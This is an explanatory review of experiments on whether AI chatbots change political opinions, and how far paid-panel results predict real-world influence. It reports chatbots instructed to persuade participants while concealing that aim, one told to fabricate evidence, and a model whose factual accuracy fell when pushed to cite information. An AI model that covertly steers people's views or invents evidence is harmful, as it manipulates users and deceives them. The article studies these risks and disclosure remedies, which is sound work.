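# How well paid-panel experiments predict the real-world influence of AI chatbots

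## What paid-panel experiments measure and what a forecast needs

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn how to reply by training on large amounts of text. Whoever deploys a chatbot can instruct it to argue for almost any position. Researchers have been testing for several years whether conversations with chatbots change people's opinions about policies and candidates, and in experiments they usually do. The largest set of these experiments, run in Britain, had about 77,000 participants.

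Most of the participants come from a paid panel, a pool of people who take part in online studies for money. Academics often use the one run by the company Prolific. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot as the best evidence available, but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Outside a study, nobody pays people to talk politics with a chatbot, and they decide for themselves whether to do it, for how long and about what. How far the experimental results apply there is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, settings, treatments and outcomes other than those studied.

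### A typical experiment

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical paid-panel study. The researchers recruited 5,198 people through Prolific in December 2024. In such studies, a panel member sees a listing with the task's length and pay, clicks on it, reads a consent page and begins a questionnaire. Chen and colleagues put the full cost of one conversation at about $2.39, including the participant's pay, Prolific's fee and computing.

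The participant first answers some background questions and, in most such studies, rates their agreement with the position at issue. Software then assigns each person to a group at random. In this case the position was that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge to residents. Two of the four groups chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic, under instructions to win them over. The researchers took much of the advice in those instructions from training materials for persuasive conversations between people: use simple language, listen, show compassion, anticipate objections. In one of these groups the chatbot introduced itself as an AI and in the other as a human. A third group watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. The control group watched a video about something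 else. (Other researchers often give the control group a neutral chat with the same chatbot, so that everybody spends the time typing.)

The conversations were short, with participants taking a median of four turns and typing a median of just under 100 words, compared with 258 from the chatbot. One participant objected that public money should go first to people who had followed the legal route. The chatbot acknowledged that this was a fair concern, but replied that many of these students have no legal route, because an employer would have to sponsor them for skills they cannot acquire without college.

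Afterwards everyone rated three statements about immigrants and college costs on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the three into an index. The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

*persuasive effect = average final rating after the persuasive chat − average final rating in the control group*

It was 0.363 of a scale point, with a margin of error of roughly 0.05. On the tuition statement alone, support rose by about 13 percentage points.

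Analysts estimate the chatbot's effect by subtracting the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's, rather than each person's first rating from their second. People sometimes change an answer merely because they have thought about the question twice, and the control group shows how often that happens. The first rating lets analysts compare people who started from similar positions, which removes a good deal of noise.

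### What random assignment settles

Because these experiments assign participants to the persuasive chatbot at random, the groups are similar on average in age, party, mood and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Any later difference between them must come from the treatment or from chance, and the margin of error shows how much chance could plausibly contribute. The comparison can still be biased if, say, people who dislike the chat quit halfway and leave a more receptive group behind. Chen and colleagues checked for this kind of uneven dropout. With such checks, the result is sound for these participants and this task.

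But the experiment randomized only which of the four groups each person joined. It did not randomly select the 5,198 participants from the American public, or the topic, the instructions to the chatbot or the questions at the end. In *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, Druckman (2022) treats external validity as confidence that a relationship holds across variation in actors, treatments, outcomes and settings, and uses these four dimensions to explain why good scholars seem to contradict one another. Some conclude that campaigns clearly persuade voters, others that sizeable effects are very unlikely, and each conclusion may be accurate for the cases studied.

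In chatbot experiments, the people may differ from those a forecast covers, because Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States have all signed up to answer questions for money. The setting may also differ, since a participant hears one speaker without interruption, while a voter during an election campaign hears several who contradict each other. The treatment is a conversation in which the chatbot openly argues for a position, whereas an everyday assistant mostly helps with emails and recipes and might touch on politics once a week. The outcome is a rating on a scale a minute after the chat, but a campaign or a regulator usually cares about a vote, a donation, or at least an opinion that lasts until the next month.

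### Reach and effect

A forecast of real influence is about a whole population, much of which may never open the conversation. The quantity it needs is this:

*average shift in a population = reach × average effect among those reached*

Reach is the share of the population that encounters the persuasive message in a given setting. The formula is arithmetic and doesn't depend on any theory of persuasion. People who never encounter the message don't shift (assuming that nobody passes the arguments on to them), so the average shift across the population equals the average shift among those reached, multiplied by reach. The second factor, the average shift among those reached, has to be measured for the people who encounter the message in that setting and under the conditions they encounter it in. They may be on a phone, half paying attention and free to leave.

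A paid-panel experiment changes both factors, reach and the effect on the people reached. The researcher decides that participants will encounter the message, a design known as forced exposure, so reach is close to 1. The experiment then measures the effect on people who joined a panel and are paid for their attention. Discounting the result for low real-world reach therefore corrects for forced exposure but not for paid attention or panel membership.

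Suppose a chatbot moves a paid panel by 10 points on a 0–100 scale. A campaign then takes 100,000 voters and invites a random half of them to talk to the same chatbot. Of the 50,000 invited, 1,000 accept. They skim and leave early, and the conversation moves them by 4 points. Averaged over everyone invited, the shift is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people receive it. Dividing it by 0.02, the share who accepted, recovers the 4-point effect among those who talked to the chatbot, which statisticians call the complier average causal effect. The division is valid only if the invitation itself changes nobody's mind and the uninvited don't use the chatbot. A forecaster who used the panel's 10 points to predict the average shift among everyone invited would overestimate it by a factor of 125. One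 who corrected for reach but kept the 10 points would predict 0.2 points, still two and a half times the actual shift.

Low reach is a problem for the campaign, but not necessarily for a company whose assistant people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots and chatbot makers already had 121 million daily users in March 2025. At that scale, even a small effect could matter. An eight-week field experiment in 2026 was designed to measure the effect of a persuasive assistant in everyday use.

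Any forecast needs two further adjustments, the first of which is for persistence. Five weeks after the tuition experiment, 3,412 of the participants, about two thirds, answered the questions again. The effect on the index had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 of a scale point, a little over half its original size. The effect on the tuition statement had fallen from about 13 percentage points to about 5, less than 40 per cent of its original size. The rate of decay therefore depends on the outcome chosen, and a forecaster needs to say which rate an election forecast uses.

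The other adjustment is for what the AI conversation displaces. The control group's video isn't about tuition, so the experiment compares the chatbot with no persuasion at all. Outside the experiment, people might have spent those ten minutes on a news story, a friend or a campaign advertisement, any of which can also move opinion. The teacher's video raised the index by 0.349, an effect statistically indistinguishable from the chatbot's. In a second experiment with 5,267 people and three issues, Chen and colleagues used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and again found no consistent advantage for the chatbot. A chatbot that replaced such advertisements, among people paying equal attention, would have added almost nothing. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) has since found, in tests on 19,145 people, that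 newer models outperform campaign advertisements.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists were splitting persuasion into two factors long before chatbots. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) modelled opinion change as two steps, in which a person receives a political message and then accepts or rejects it. His 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, turned this into one of the most influential theories in the field. Receiving a message requires taking it in as well as being reached by it. Chen and colleagues apply the two steps to AI and point out that almost all research on chatbot persuasion has measured only whether people accept the message.

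Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, quote the book's axioms. The more engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People also resist arguments that clash with their general outlook, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Political interest therefore makes people more likely to receive a message but less likely to be persuaded by one that clashes with their outlook. If this is right, the voters who would volunteer for a political chat are often the ones best able to resist its arguments, and a paid panel, which also delivers the chat to uninterested people, will overstate how much it would persuade volunteers.

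The evidence for the second half of that reasoning is weaker than for the first. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested the theory on a survey of 3,609 Canadian voters during the 1988 election, in which free trade with the United States was the main issue. Reception did depend on awareness, since 65 per cent of the most politically aware third knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30 per cent of the least aware third. But among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion on free trade to their prior outlook. One election dominated by a heavily debated issue cannot refute the theory, but the result is reason enough to measure how persuadable chatbot volunteers are instead of deducing it.

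The third part of Zaller's theory says that people answer survey questions by averaging over whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come most easily. A rating given right after a chat will therefore reflect the chatbot's arguments more than one given after five weeks of other news, which is one plausible explanation for the decay in the tuition study. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) defends the core of the model but concedes that his book overstated the importance of opinions stated in surveys. He cites Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans readily adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. A chatbot could likewise change people's survey answers while changing few of their votes.

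In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland addressed the gap between experiments and ordinary life. During the Second World War he had run experiments for the US War Department on the "Why We Fight" films, using soldiers at army training centres as a captive audience. By the late 1950s, surveys and experiments disagreed about how many people persuasion affects. According to Irving Janis's encyclopedia entry *Hovland, Carl I*, surveys gave the impression that mass communication affects very few people, while in experiments a single exposure to a persuasive message influenced between a third and a half of the audience.

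Hovland argued that both were right, but about different situations. Experimenters used captive audiences and tended to pick remote or unfamiliar issues, on which people have few established views to defend. Survey researchers studied people who had chosen what to read and hear, on issues in which they were deeply involved. In the formula above, the experimenters had fixed reach at 1 and had also chosen conditions that favour a large effect. Paid-panel studies of chatbots also use captive audiences, and their issues are also unfamiliar when researchers choose policies that participants have seldom thought about. Hovland wanted researchers to combine the two methods.

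### Which way the errors run

Several features of panel experiments can bias a forecast, in different directions. One is the demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researchers want or expect. This probably inflates results more often than not, since participants can easily guess the purpose of a chatbot that keeps praising one policy. But a participant who resents the pressure may answer the other way.

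Panel members who type four words and click onward barely engage with the chatbot's message, so an experiment with many of them will underestimate the message's effect on people who pay attention. But even a bored panel member may pay more attention than a distracted user at home.

Sample selection can bias a forecast because panel members may differ from the people the forecast is about. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts from Prolific participants with transcripts from people recruited through ads on Meta's platforms. The Prolific participants appeared more persuadable or more willing to engage than the typical American, which would lead the panel to overstate the effect. On other topics a panel could understate it, for instance if experienced survey-takers have learned to distrust what studies show them.

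Forced exposure overstates reach because every participant has to see the message, and it probably overstates the effect too. Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect of their persuasive videos would remain if they ran as unskippable YouTube advertisements. The 12 who replied gave a median answer of 14 per cent, with individual guesses from 1 to 60. These are opinions about videos rather than measurements of chatbots, and the wide range mainly indicates how little evidence the experts had.

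Experiments can also understate influence if they measure opinions only immediately after the conversation. Hovland and his co-workers found that a message from a distrusted source could have almost no effect at first but a visible one some weeks later, once people no longer connected the argument with its source. If people discount a chatbot's arguments because they come from a chatbot, an immediate rating would miss that delayed effect. There was no sign of this in the tuition study, where the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it was labeled as a human or an AI, and its effect shrank with time.

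The more serious limitation is that participants have only a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users trust them and grow attached to them, which a ten-minute study cannot capture. Real users also choose when to ask. A voter who asks a familiar assistant about a ballot measure the night before an election may be undecided, attentive and about to vote, and the panel average could well be too low an estimate of the assistant's influence on that voter.

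## The largest chatbot persuasion experiments of 2025

Many of the commonly quoted figures on chatbot persuasion come from two sets of experiments published in late 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* team tested arguments about hundreds of British policy questions. The *Nature* team tested arguments about candidates in three national elections and about a ballot measure in Massachusetts. Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent.

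### Policy arguments in Britain

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies run on Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults fluent in English. The studies had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, for the usually quoted total of 76,977. But many people took part more than once, so the total includes only 42,357 different people. If nobody entered the same study twice, about seven in ten participants in the second and third studies had already been in an earlier one.

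To take part, people first had to write a few sentences about what they would change in the world and why. Those whose answers a language model marked as incoherent were excluded. The consent form said the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. Software then drew one of 707 political positions at random, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Participants rated the position on three 0–100 scales and explained their view in writing. The researchers left out topics that referred directly to individual people.

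Most participants then chatted with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of the position without revealing this goal. Most of the control group also chatted with a model, but about dogs, working from home or the iPhone. Afterwards, everyone rated the position again on the same three scales.

In the average condition, the persuasive chat moved opinion by 9.4 points on the 0–100 scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The weakest model, a very small one, moved opinion by about one point, and a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved it by almost 12. The researchers also used machine learning to pick the combinations of model, instructions and training that should persuade best. Conversations using those combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points overall and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. A campaign would presumably look for the best combination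 too, so 15.9 is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the effect of a deliberate effort, but a poor one for an assistant that nobody has tuned to persuade.

Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants dropped out after assignment without giving a final rating. Dropout was slightly uneven across groups. In the second study, 4.9 per cent of those assigned to GPT-4.5 left, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. When the researchers assumed everyone who left had kept their original opinion, GPT-4.5's effect fell by only about half a point.

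At the end of each study, the researchers told participants that they were measuring whether AI could persuade people. Because of repeat participation, most people in the later studies had presumably read this before they started. An older version of GPT-4o, used in all three studies, had an effect of 8.4 to 8.6 points each time, so knowing the purpose doesn't seem to have changed the answers much. However, the issues differed between studies, and participants weren't randomly assigned to know the purpose, as they would be in a proper test of demand effects.

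### A conversation compared with a short message

Some participants read a single 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points with GPT-4o and 6.9 points with GPT-4.5, while a conversation moved it by a further 2.9 and 3.6 points, respectively. The message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, which typically lasted nine minutes.

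A month after the first study, the researchers asked participants about the same issues again. Among those who answered both times, the effect of the GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36 per cent of its original size. The effect of a second conversation, on another issue, had fallen to 42 per cent of its original size. Hackenburg and colleagues rightly take this as evidence of durable change, but their supplementary tables show that the effect of the short message had fallen only from about 6 points to 3.0. After a month, the conversation's effect was less than a quarter of a point larger than the message's.

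The message group was small, and its remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so the conversation may have kept some of its lead. Still, the study provides little reason to predict that a conversation will have a larger effect than a message after a month. Getting someone to read 200 words is also much easier than getting them to argue with a chatbot for nine minutes.

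The debriefing may have made the persuasive effect fade faster, because it told participants that the model had been trying to persuade them and encouraged them to reflect on how it had influenced them. A real campaign would not do this. But participants whose ratings had moved also had to write down why, which may have made the effect last longer, since people may hold on longer to an opinion they have justified in their own words.

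### Persuasion by quantity of information

Each persuasive chatbot received one of eight sets of instructions at random. Those told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, versus 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots told to use moral reframing (tying the position to the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (first drawing out the listener's views at length) did worse than those told only to be persuasive, although both techniques have a good reputation among campaigners. Tailoring the arguments to information the model had about the participant added less than half a point.

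Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in the conversations and found that, across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not all have to be true. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. But a model explicitly told to fabricate evidence persuaded no better than one given the ordinary information instructions.

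The researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, so the apparent effect of more claims may partly come from something else that changed with them, such as a more authoritative tone. But if the amount of information is what persuades people, the effect should depend heavily on attention. A participant who has agreed to complete a task may read two dozen claims, while someone glancing at a phone on the bus may read far fewer.

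### Candidates and a ballot measure

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade people about the 2024 contest between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, a harder target than policy positions people have seldom thought about. They recruited 2,306 Americans from online panels: 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot arguing for Harris or for Trump, and to a conversation about policy or personal character. Participants named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and the chatbot built its case around it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation lasted three rounds, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to stay polite and factual.

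*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two of the paper's referees, puts the effect at 2–3 points on a scale from full support for one candidate to full support for the other. The effect was larger among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, and larger in conversations about policy. About a third of it remained when the researchers contacted participants again more than a month later.

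Another referee pointed out that a committed supporter can drop from 100 to 98 without getting any closer to switching sides. Lin and colleagues replied with a second measure, in which participants said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. Answers shifted by about 2 percentage points in the chatbot's direction, so at least some people switched their stated vote. Their actual votes are unknown. The team debriefed participants before election day so that the experiment would not affect the result.

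Researchers disagree about how the effect compares with that of political advertising. Vargiu and Nai call it larger than the average effect of political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the effects across the three national elections as several times larger than those of typical advertisements. Lin and colleagues were more cautious by the end of the review process, and wrote that the effects were "not that much larger", particularly in the American contest. The benchmark for advertisements comes from earlier experiments with different participants, questions and elections, so Chen and colleagues' side-by-side test, which found no consistent difference, is the fairer comparison for models of that generation.

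The other contests produced much larger effects. In the week before the November 2024 election, 501 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, and support moved by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. Some of the groups were small, and one analysis covers only 99 strong opponents. After referees complained that the paper focused too much on the United States, the team added experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada, where the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Among people who had intended to vote for the other side, stated vote choice shifted by roughly 10 percentage points. In its reply to the referees, the team describes the Canadian and Polish effects as two to three times the American ones in one passage and an order of magnitude larger in another,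 so the exact ratio is unclear.

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. They cite the experiments of Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who seemed firmly committed to them, by amounts similar to the Canadian, Polish and Massachusetts effects. Few committed believers will have met a patient opponent with detailed evidence about their particular theory. This explanation fits Hovland's point about unfamiliar issues. One of the referees raised other possible explanations, including differences in research design, polarization and the number of competitive parties. The experiments covered too few contests to tell which explanation is right.

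The contest matters more than the model when forecasting a chatbot's influence. The team compared three models in Canada and two in Poland and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. But the effect differed by a factor of at least three between the American presidential race and the Massachusetts ballot measure. Using an average from British policy issues to predict a shift in a presidential election would therefore be a serious mistake, even if voters were as attentive as panel members.

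The Canadian and Polish experiments also support the British finding about information, since chatbots forbidden to use facts persuaded significantly less. A referee objected that the instruction ruled out rationality and critical thinking along with facts, and called it "extremely lobotomizing". The comparison therefore shows that a chatbot needs some form of reasoned argument, but it is weaker evidence that facts in particular matter. In Poland, chatbots that did not personalize their arguments did about as well as the others, as did chatbots given no advice on how to persuade. An operator would apparently need no special skill in writing instructions.

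### What the referees said about generalizing

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies to them. The first referee was concerned about selection, writing that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, especially on a survey platform where they expect to complete a task. Real voters, the referee wrote, are distracted, cynical or reluctant. The same referee doubted that a shift of 2–3 points would have a meaningful effect in a national election full of competing messages. Another asked whether the people who stayed in the conversation were those who got on better with language models.

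Lin and colleagues accepted much of this. They added to the paper that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may show larger effects than people who don't. They also wrote that getting voters to engage with a chatbot at all would be a major challenge, particularly supporters of the other side, who had moved most. Reach and effect are therefore likely to be negatively related. The largest effects in the paper were among the people a campaign would find hardest to recruit, so multiplying those effects by an average rate of uptake would give too high a forecast.

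They still argued that such chatbots could influence election outcomes "if deployed at large scale", but the experiments did not measure how many people the chatbots would reach.

The first referee asked the team to examine which participants were persuaded most, and to label the analysis exploratory. People who were more involved in politics were persuaded less, and people with greater trust in AI were persuaded more. If the pattern is real, it fits Zaller's expectation that politically engaged volunteers are harder to persuade. But people who choose to discuss an election with a chatbot probably also trust AI more than average, which would make the panel figure too low for them.

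### Topic, disclosure, exit and pay

The researchers chose the topic in the British studies. In the American study, participants chose the issue, but the researchers had already decided that the conversation would be about the election and which candidate the chatbot would support. Neither design covers someone who asks a chatbot about a policy because they have just received a letter about it from the council. That person may be easier to influence because they haven't made up their mind, or harder because the policy affects them.

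Participants in both experiments knew they were talking to an AI or had been told they might be, so the results apply most directly to AI that people recognize as AI. They are a weaker guide to accounts that pass as human, even though the label made no difference in the tuition experiment. The British chatbots concealed their aim, though this was hard to do while arguing for a single policy for nine minutes.

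The two experiments set different conversation lengths. The American conversation had three rounds. In Britain, participants could stop after two turns or continue for up to ten for the same fixed fee, and they took seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people found discussing politics with an AI engaging.

The control group suggests a different reading, that most of the extra time had nothing to do with politics. In the first study, people in the persuasive conversations sent an average of 6.9 messages, and people chatting about pets, phones and books sent 6.8. The gap was wider in the third study, at roughly 5.8 to 5.0, so politics may have held people a little longer. People may also have enjoyed talking to a chatbot, felt that a paid task deserved a proper effort, or worried that a researcher would reject a minimal one.

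Because the fee was fixed, every additional minute lowered the participant's hourly rate. People who disliked the conversation therefore had a financial reason to end it, and most carried on. This makes it reasonable to expect that a campaign could keep somebody talking for several minutes once they had started. The study doesn't show whether they would start, because everybody in it had already accepted a task, consented to a possible conversation with an AI and set aside the time for it.

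Longer conversations are not necessarily more persuasive. In the first British study, participants sent the most messages, 7.5 to 7.9 on average, to chatbots instructed to use deep canvassing. They sent only 6.6 to 6.8 to chatbots instructed to supply information, but those chatbots persuaded them more. A company that measured its chatbot's influence by the time people spent with it would therefore rank these two approaches in the wrong order.

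Hackenburg and colleagues write that real-world use "faces a critical bottleneck", because it is unclear whether people "will voluntarily sustain cognitively demanding political discussions" with an AI outside a survey. They also expect comparisons between treatments to carry over better than absolute effect sizes, since earlier research found that effects in online samples correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative ones. If so, the advantage of factual arguments over storytelling should hold up elsewhere, but the 9.4-point effect may not. The representative samples in that research also consisted of people answering a survey, so the correlation is evidence about how much it matters who takes part, but not about whether people would choose to have these discussions on their own.

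### The wider record

Earlier experiments made AI look less persuasive. According to Tadepalli's summary, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders and found the two about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

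Chatbots have compared better with human persuasion in later experiments that used stronger models. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues, prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000. After further coaching, the experts could tie with an AI only when it had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length, which again suggests that the advantage comes from the volume of information. The AI also raised almost three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, so its advantage was not limited to changing stated opinions. Together with Chen, Kalla and Le's finding that newer models outperform campaign advertisements, these results suggest that the 2025 papers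 now understate how much a chatbot can influence an attentive participant.

Tadepalli accepts the laboratory results but argues that they have not translated into real-world influence. If every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, Tadepalli reasons, the effects should be visible by now. This is a useful challenge to reading 9.4 points as a prediction. But the absence of visible effects could mean either that few people had such conversations or that many did and were not persuaded. A campaign could solve the first problem by finding a better way to start conversations, whereas the second would mean that the panel estimates of persuasion were too high.

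## Whether participants say what researchers want to hear

One reason the panel estimates could be too high is that some participants may report a change of mind they haven't had, which is called a demand effect. When participants see the same rating scale again after a chatbot has argued for a policy, most can work out what the researchers hope to find. Moving a slider ten points is easy, and a participant may do it to be helpful, or because reporting no change feels rude after the chatbot has patiently made its case.

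The control group doesn't solve this problem, because people who have been chatting about dogs or the iPhone have no hint of which way their opinion on carbon emissions ought to go. The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, break the measured effect into three parts:

*measured effect = real effect + demand effect in the treatment group − demand effect in the control group*

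The demand effects in the two groups cancel only if they are equal. Random assignment doesn't make them equal, because the persuasive chat itself gives participants a hint about what the researchers want to hear.

### Orne's good subject

The idea that participants try to please researchers goes back to Martin Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), which described how far people would go to cooperate with a researcher. Acquaintances who had agreed to do a favour asked "Why?" when told it was five push-ups, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" In another trial, the experimenter gave each person some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on every sheet, and left. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did.

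These were informal trials with three or four people in a group. Orne's explanation was that participants want the study to succeed, so they try to be a "good subject" by working out the hypothesis and helping to confirm it, often without quite realizing it. One clue to the hypothesis is a test given both before and after some treatment, because then "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

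Orne expected cues to have the strongest effect when they convey the experiment's purpose without making it blatant. Participants who see exactly what the experimenter wants may try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction. A chatbot that spends nine minutes defending one policy makes the purpose fairly blatant, so Orne's theory doesn't clearly predict which way the ratings will err. Asking participants afterwards whether they guessed the purpose is a poor check, because they know that having guessed may make them useless to the study, and the researcher would also rather not find out.

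The political scientists Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that asking the same question before and after a treatment does little to distort the result, and many researchers now cite them to justify the design. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

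### Telling participants the hypothesis

If participants try to confirm what they think the hypothesis is, telling them the hypothesis should make the effects larger. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected. One experiment tested whether partisans prefer a news story from an outlet friendly to their party, and another tested whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy.

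Telling participants the hypothesis did not make the effects larger, even in versions where different groups heard opposite hypotheses. The researchers then offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect in the democracy experiment by 14 percentage points. It did not change the effects in samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

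Many participants had not taken in the hypothesis. About a third of participants who weren't told it could pick it from a list afterwards, and in the first survey, stating it plainly raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) relays an objection from a researcher named Sood that demand effects were absent only because participants weren't paying attention. This matters for chatbot studies because they screen out people who write incoherently and then require several replies, so the remaining participants have probably noticed which side the chatbot is on.

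Mummolo and Peterson also estimated a worst case by comparing people who had guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment with people who hadn't. The effect was somewhat larger among those who had guessed it, although the difference could easily be due to chance. If the whole difference came from participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear, a true effect of about 18 percentage points would be measured as 20 or 21.

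In a more recent test on Prolific, reported in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis before a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma or an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Participants revised their beliefs about what the researchers expected but did not change their answers. Across psychology as a whole, however, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies and found that stating the hypothesis shifted answers towards it by 0.21 standard deviations (SD), with a 95 per cent interval from 0.12 to 0.31, though the effect varied a lot between studies.

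None of these tests involved a chatbot. Mummolo and Peterson suggest that online surveys resist demand effects partly because no researcher is present for participants to please. But a chatbot responds politely to what participants say and answers their objections, so some may not want to disappoint it.

### Asking for higher and lower answers

De Quidt and colleagues deliberately push participants in both directions instead of trying to hide the purpose of an experiment. They use the results to put upper and lower bounds on the true effect.

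Suppose a chatbot experiment finds an average final rating of 65 after a persuasive chat and 53 after a chat about dogs, an effect of 12 points. The researchers repeat it with one extra sentence before the final question. The sentence tells half of each group that the researchers expect higher ratings than people would normally give, and the other half that the researchers expect lower ones. The averages for these two halves are 67 and 63 after the persuasive chat, and 54 and 51 after the dog chat.

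The lowest plausible effect is 9 points (63 − 54), the gap between persuaded people who were nudged down and control participants who were nudged up. The highest is 16 points (67 − 51), the gap between persuaded people who were nudged up and control participants who were nudged down. Demand can therefore explain at most 3 of the original 12 points.

The method assumes that the explicit request is at least as strong as any hint already in the experiment. It also fails if too many people do the opposite of what the researchers request. When de Quidt and colleagues had people do the same task twice, the second time with a request, about 65 per cent changed their behaviour in the requested direction, 30 per cent didn't change it and 5 per cent changed it in the opposite direction.

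"Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand" tested how much people change their behavior when told what researchers expect or want. It used eleven standard tasks, mostly games about sharing, investing or earning money, with about 19,000 participants. The average gap between people nudged toward higher responses and people nudged toward lower ones was 0.13 SD with a mild wording ("We expect that participants...") and 0.6 SD with a stronger one ("You will do us a favor if..."). In a key-pressing task, the effect of paying people by results lay between 0.67 and 0.75 SD under the mild wording and between 0.23 and 1.21 SD under the strong one. Pay clearly made people work harder in both cases, but the size of the effect is much less certain if participants may be trying hard to please researchers.

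The mild wording is probably a stronger signal of what researchers want to hear than anything in an ordinary survey. It is less clear that the wording is a stronger signal than a long one-sided conversation, so a cautious researcher would use both wordings in chatbot experiments.

### Disclosing the chatbot's instructions

The most informative test with an actual chatbot comes from research on transparency rules. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act began requiring chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. In the week before, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether a notice to that effect reduces persuasion, and whether disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do helps.

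The researchers recruited 1,500 UK adults through Prolific and took 60 policy positions from Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments. They favoured positions on which people had been persuadable, with original effects between 10.1 and 21.3 points. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and used the most effective instructions from the earlier work, which told it to support its arguments with facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal. The survey presented the conversation as outreach by a campaign for the policy. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation and could continue for up to six.

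One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a banner that stayed on screen during the chat. The third saw the same card with the heading "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", followed by the position the chatbot would defend, the method it would use and its instruction to conceal its aim. The card also quoted the opening of the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot behaved identically in all three groups because the server never received information about which group each participant was in.

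| Disclosure | Average change in rating (0–100) | Difference from no disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | – |
| AI label | 13.1 | 0.06 (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08) |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 | −6.77 (95% interval −9.19 to −4.36) |

The differences in the last column adjust for participants' first ratings, so they don't exactly equal the differences between the averages. Only 79 per cent of the last group remembered the disclosure afterwards. Among people who took in the disclosure because they were shown it, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a larger reduction, of 8.6 points.

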